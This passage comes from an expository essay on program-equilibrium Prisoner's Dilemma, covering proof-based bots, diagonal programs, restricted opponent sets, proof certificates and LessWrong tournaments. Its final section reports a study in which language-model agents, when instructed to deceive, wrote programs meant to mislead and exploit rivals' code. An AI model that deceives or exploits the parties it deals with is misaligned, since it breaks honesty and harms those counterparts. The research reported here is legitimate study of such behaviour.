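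The approved list needs more care than the proof search, which automatically looks for proofs about the new text whenever the designer changes Combined. As Barasz and colleagues point out, the designer should list only programs that would cooperate back with the version that contains the list. R0 is a safe entry because it copies whatever Combined does, but OnlyU0 is not safe. Two designers also cannot paste each other's complete programs into their lists, because each program would then have to be longer than the other.

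Tests about third parties are still useful as additional conditions. PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, but it also requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, so the check can only make it defect against more opponents. JustBot can end up cooperating with an opponent that defects against it, because its only condition for cooperating is a third-party test.

Some designs depend on such a check. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that never refers to third parties cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. If the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, and so does CooperateBot. The agent considers only what it can prove about how its opponent treats it, so it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

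This also limits what a designer gains by joining tests with "or". When both tests refer to the combined program, every opponent that passes PrudentBot's test also passes FairBot's. A program that cooperates with any opponent that passes either test therefore behaves like FairBot, including cooperating with CooperateBot, and PrudentBot's stricter test has no effect.

### Conditions that no program can meet together

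Some pairs of opponents cannot both be partners of the same program. MIRROR cooperates only with its own text, and the respaced MIRROR cooperates only with a different text, so no program can satisfy both. A program with both on its approved list would contain both texts and more. It would therefore be identical to neither opponent, and both would exploit it.

Oesterheld gave Filan another example of such a pair. One author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate".

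Conditions on behaviour can conflict too. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, and TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Adding a test to a program therefore cannot make both of them cooperate with it. An unexploitable program always defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot never cooperates with it.

Because of these conflicts, gaining one partner may mean losing another, so a designer can't count on adding schemes to bring a program closer to cooperating with as many programs as possible. The conflicts don't force the program to break the rule, since it can defect against whichever opponents defect against it.

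An opponent can penalise any feature of a program. Barasz and colleagues show that this remains true among modal agents, whose actions cannot depend on the spacing or comments in an opponent's code. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

Duclaux and colleagues tested DupocTrollBot(k), which cooperates with every program except one specific text, DupocBot(k). They added it and CupodTrollBot to their eight programs and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. With the original eight, all 1,000 random starting populations had reached full cooperation. With the two additions, 97.5% did, and 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended. DupocTrollBot raises DefectBot's payoff by cooperating with it, but defects against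 DupocBot, so DupocBot recovers very slowly once it has become rare.

When the researchers also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, DIMDID, all 1,000 populations cooperated again. CIMCIC takes the same actions as DupocBot against the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot does not defect against it. Here a second scheme helped because it came in a separate program with a different text. (These results use the convention that the unsettled proofs do not fit within the limit.)

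It is hard to justify dismissing such opponents as unfair. Filan compared them to a story about decision theories, in which someone works out which theory you use, punches you if it is the wrong one and pays you a million dollars if it isn't. Oesterheld replied that most people would probably want the outcome to depend on what you do and not on which theory you use, but doubted that this condition was enough. TrollBot is a reason to share that doubt, because it meets the condition by responding only to behaviour. Oesterheld also said that robustness, which all these designs are supposed to have, is still an intuitive notion without a formal definition, which a game theorist at a conference had found strange.

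Barasz and colleagues thought that we shouldn't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, and wondered whether that reasoning could be made formal. Much depends on what the programmers stand to gain. In Filan's tournament, each contestant could submit up to three programs, and a market took bets on which program would win. Filan realised only afterwards that the best plan would have been to submit programs that cooperated with one favourite and defected against everything else, and then to bet on the favourite.

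## Opponents restricted so that the rule can be followed

In the impossibility theorem, the opponent can be any program, but the organiser of a game can admit only some programs. We call U exact against a set of opponents if it halts against each of them and cooperates with exactly those that cooperate with it. ListBot, for example, is exact against the eight programs in the earlier table.

U is not exact on any set of opponents that includes U's diagonal program. An exact U therefore needs opponents that cannot compute U's answer to their own text and do the opposite, whether by containing a copy of U or in some other way. No always-halting U is exact on the set of all waiting programs. A waiting program runs some computation M before it cooperates, and M can run U on the waiting program's text and loop forever if U cooperates.

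Even when an opponent passes the test, U must also be able to work out what it does. A program that counts to two million and then cooperates never runs U, but the million-step simulator still defects against it because the simulation ends before the program finishes counting.

### Opponents with less time than U

Suppose an umpire stops every opponent after 10,000 steps, recording D if it hasn't returned an answer, but lets U run for 200,000. U runs the opponent on U's source code for 10,000 steps and copies the answer, or returns D if there is none. If each simulated step takes ten steps, U needs a little over 100,000. U therefore cooperates with exactly those submitted programs that cooperate with it.

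The diagonal program runs out of time while it is still running U, so the umpire records D for it. U's simulation stops at the same point, and U defects too. An opponent's move can still depend on the text of the program it faces. If U's text has 2,000 symbols, 10,000 steps may well be enough to compare it with a stored copy. A program could then cooperate only with U, and U would copy its C.

Howard's "superior" programs have the same advantage over "inferior" ones. But two players cannot both have this advantage over each other, so no entrant is in U's position in a tournament with the same time limit for everyone.

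### Opponents that always halt

*A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) describes FOR, a small language in which every loop has a number of repetitions fixed in advance, so every program halts. Programs in it can still add, multiply, raise numbers to powers and test whether a number is prime. If the organiser admits only FOR programs, every opponent halts and the halting problem no longer arises.

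If U is a FOR program, so is its diagonal program, and U still makes an error. But U can follow the rule exactly if its designer writes it in an ordinary programming language, as an interpreter for FOR. U then runs the opponent on U's source code until the opponent answers, which it always does, and copies the answer.

This U's diagonal program would have to interpret FOR programs, and no FOR program can do that. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* explains that a language with a few basic operations either cannot interpret itself or contains programs that never halt. If a FOR program could run any FOR program on any input, then another FOR program could take a program's text, run that program on its own text and return a different answer. Given its own text, this second program would have to return an answer different from the one it returns, which is impossible.

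*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) states more generally that no always-halting program can evaluate all always-halting programs with two possible outputs. A larger always-halting language might include the interpreter for FOR, but an exact U for that language would also have to come from outside it.

At least one language whose programs all halt can interpret itself. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) reports that Brown and Palsberg built a self-interpreter for System F-omega. The language's type system restricts what a program may accept as input, which blocks the step in which a program reverses its own interpreted answer. This restriction doesn't help a U that receives its opponent's code as plain text, because the diagonal program can call U directly and doesn't need an interpreter.

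One entrant in the tournament described in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* asked whether a language limited to primitive recursion, which has only loops like FOR's, would be better. Another objected that programs could then no longer simulate their opponents. The organiser could add a built-in command that runs the opponent, but this would undo the restriction, because two Copiers could use it to run each other forever.

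### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues point out that a computer can work out the result of any match between two modal agents, the proof-based programs that include FairBot and PrudentBot, without searching for proofs. Two members of the group wrote a program that checked the paper's results. The method uses the sequence of hypothetical worlds that appeared in the argument about WaitFairBot:

1. In world 0, count every statement of the form "PA proves S" as true.
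2. In each later world, count "PA proves S" as true if S was true in all earlier worlds.
3. Work out both agents' actions in each world, and stop when two worlds in a row agree on every "PA proves" statement.

Each "PA proves" statement can change only once, from true to false, so the process always ends. The actions in the last world are the agents' real actions. Here is the match between FairBot and Z, the agent that cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates.

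| World | "PA proves that Z cooperates" | "PA proves that FairBot cooperates" | FairBot | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | C | D |
| 1 | False | True | D | D |
| 2 | False | False | D | C |
| 3 | False | False | D | C |

FairBot misses a cooperator, even though a few lines of calculation are enough to predict the result.

The set of modal agents fails the test because it contains Z, which reverses the answer of every always-halting opponent U by using proofs about U instead of running it. If U cooperates with Z, a record of U's run can be turned into a PA proof that U cooperates, so Z defects. If U defects, PA has no proof that it cooperates, so Z cooperates. A designer could build the world-by-world method into a player, but that player would also fail to match Z's choice, because the method predicts how Z treats other modal agents and the new player is not a modal agent.

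FairBot follows the rule exactly if the organiser excludes agents that may cooperate because a proof is missing. Suppose that every permitted agent cooperates only when certain proofs exist, with its requirements joined by "and" or "or". If such an agent cooperates with FairBot, the proofs it needs exist. PA can check them, so PA proves that the agent cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it cooperates with exactly the permitted agents that cooperate with it.

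PrudentBot, TrollBot, CooperateBot (which needs no proof) and DefectBot belong to this smaller set, but Z does not. FairBot doesn't need an oracle here if players submit their agents as logical formulas and the organiser works out the results. DupocBot has to find the proofs itself, so it can still miss a cooperator when the proofs are too long.

### Opponents that bring their own proof

DupocBot's search is so long that Duclaux and colleagues proved what it would find instead of running it for their table of results. U could avoid searching by requiring each opponent to attach a proof that it cooperates with U. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar method, proof-carrying code, in which a host checks evidence from outside against its own safety policy.

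Each entry now consists of a program and a certificate. U returns C if the certificate is a valid proof that the entry cooperates with U, and D otherwise. Checking a proof is quick compared with searching for one. U always halts, and it cannot be exploited if the proof system proves only true statements.

If the organiser admits only entries with valid certificates, U is exact, but so is CooperateBot, because every permitted opponent cooperates. If the organiser admits everyone, U defects against every cooperator without a valid certificate, even CooperateBot. A cooperator may lack one because its programmer didn't know how to write the proof or left a gap in it.

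Some cooperators could never obtain a valid certificate. One example is an entry whose program runs U on the whole entry, including its certificate, and does the opposite of what U does. If U accepted the certificate, the program would defect, and the certificate would have proved something false. So U rejects every certificate attached to this program, and the program cooperates. Its author can then easily prove that the rejected entry cooperates, but attaching that proof creates a new entry, which the proof doesn't cover.

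Certificates also make the order of publication important. A program's author needs to see U's code before proving anything about how the program treats U, unless the program cooperates with everyone. If both players check certificates, neither certificate can just be a record of the other player's check, since each record would have to be longer than the other.

Writing the proofs has become much easier. With language models writing most of the code, Duclaux and colleagues finished their Lean formalization in about two months. A programmer who can explain why a program cooperates may therefore not have to write the formal proof by hand.

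### A different program for each set

Canning similarly showed in 1992 that rational play needs a different algorithm for each domain of games and opponents. One such domain combines a natural class of solvable games with opponents that use rational algorithms. In this domain, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium if both players' algorithms are common knowledge.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so Canning's rational players do not follow the rule of cooperating with exactly those who cooperate with them. Whether a program can follow the rule exactly also depends on which opponents it may face. The simulator that stops after 10,000 steps fails against a FOR program that needs 10,001 steps to cooperate. The FOR interpreter has no such limit, but it might never finish if extended to run programs in an ordinary language.

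A designer can combine these two programs into one that runs valid FOR programs to the end and everything else for 10,000 steps. It is exact against FOR programs and against opponents that the umpire stops after 10,000 steps. But it always halts, so it has a diagonal program of its own, which belongs to neither set.

### Whether anyone would write the troublesome opponents

Rubinstein's view is that the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits, such as time and memory. Many of the errors described so far fit this view, including a timed simulator's failure against an opponent that only counts. Rubinstein also calls it a very strong assumption that a player knows the opponent's algorithm. In an ordinary equilibrium, players may know how others behave from watching them, which is much less than having their code.

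Barasz and colleagues also call their setting artificial, since it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations. They expect to meet agents that ignore predictions, such as DefectBot, and agents that use them meaningfully, such as FairBot. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" against these agents. They did not expect TrollBot and JustBot to arise naturally, and a diagonal program looks at least as contrived.

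Once U's code is public, however, someone may write a contrived opponent on purpose. Whether this is worth doing depends on which error U makes. Against an unexploitable U, the diagonal program earns 0, which is less than DefectBot would earn. Against a U that never defects against a cooperator, it earns 4, the highest payoff in the game.

The argument that contrived opponents are unlikely is therefore much stronger for unexploitable programs than for programs that cooperate by default. When an unexploitable program fails to cooperate with a cooperator, it will mostly be by accident, because the cooperator is slow or hard to analyse. But defectors already benefit from being hard to analyse when they play CupodBot, which cooperates by default, so exploiting it may not require a diagonal program.

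### What people submitted

The 2013 tournament took place on LessWrong, an online forum. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time.

No program can reliably match a random choice that it cannot see. Against an opponent that flips a fair coin, any program breaks the rule half the time. Against the winner, even a program that always defected would break it about 20% of the time. This limit does not come from the halting problem, and more computing power would not remove it.

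Luck also affected the scores. Three entries that always cooperated got 24, 26 and 28 points. In the 100 reruns, their averages were all between 26.0 and 26.2, and the winner fell to third place.

The more elaborate programs often failed for ordinary reasons. The entry that defected against everyone was meant to be a conditional cooperator that copied its opponent's simulated move only if the opponent passed an additional test of how it handled source code. Its author had expected many more programs of this kind and much more mutual cooperation.

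The simulator that ran out of time against Quinn's program cooperated with this one. It tested opponents against a disguised DefectBot and copied the simulated move of those that passed. Its author had removed some features at the last minute because of bugs, and couldn't tell whether the other program had exploited it or got lucky. The entry that came last used a much cruder test. It cooperated with programs that did not contain certain words, so it cooperated with a plain DefectBot.

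One commenter thought the serious contestants had spent too much effort on outwitting each other and too little on handling simple programs correctly. Contestants had not seen each other's entries in advance, so none could write a diagonal program against a particular rival. The tournament therefore provides little evidence of what people would do with a published U.

Eleven programs entered another LessWrong tournament in 2014. They could run one another but not read each other's code, and each pair played 100 rounds. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times, and in 963 runs the same three programs reached the final, cooperated with each other throughout and tied. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. They were designed to find the best reply, which includes exploiting opponents that never retaliate, so they were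 not attempts to follow the rule.

### What language models submitted

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could tell from a program's source code if it would cooperate. Given 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

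The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 87.6% of the programs. Its accuracy was 88.0% when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. At 88% accuracy, it was wrong about roughly 29 programs. None of these errors comes from undecidability, because running a program for ten rounds, as the researchers did, gives the answer. The programs also had no access to the models' predictions, so they could not do the opposite of what was predicted.

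In a second experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs. Each run had ten stages. At each stage, two agents based on the model each wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each agent could read the opponent's previous one. The researchers did ten runs for each pairing of three types of agent:

- Payoff maximisers had instructions only to score as highly as possible.
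- Cooperative maximisers also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- Deceptive maximisers had instructions to mislead the opponent where this would help.

The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take the other player's coins. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how each new program related to the opponent's previous one. It classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage as independent of the opponent's code. Deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit a weakness and were the only ones that often wrote code designed mainly to mislead. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences.

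So authors who can read a rival's code do write programs aimed at it, at least when their instructions reward this. These attempts were only moderately successful. Cooperative agents earned less against the other two types, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. An agent could repair its program after each stage, so an attack on the old version might not work on the new one. A program whose owner cannot change it after publication would not have this protection.

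Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and the agents settled on variants of TIT-FOR-TAT. A program that plays ten rounds can respond to its opponent's earlier moves, so it has less need to predict the next move from the opponent's code.
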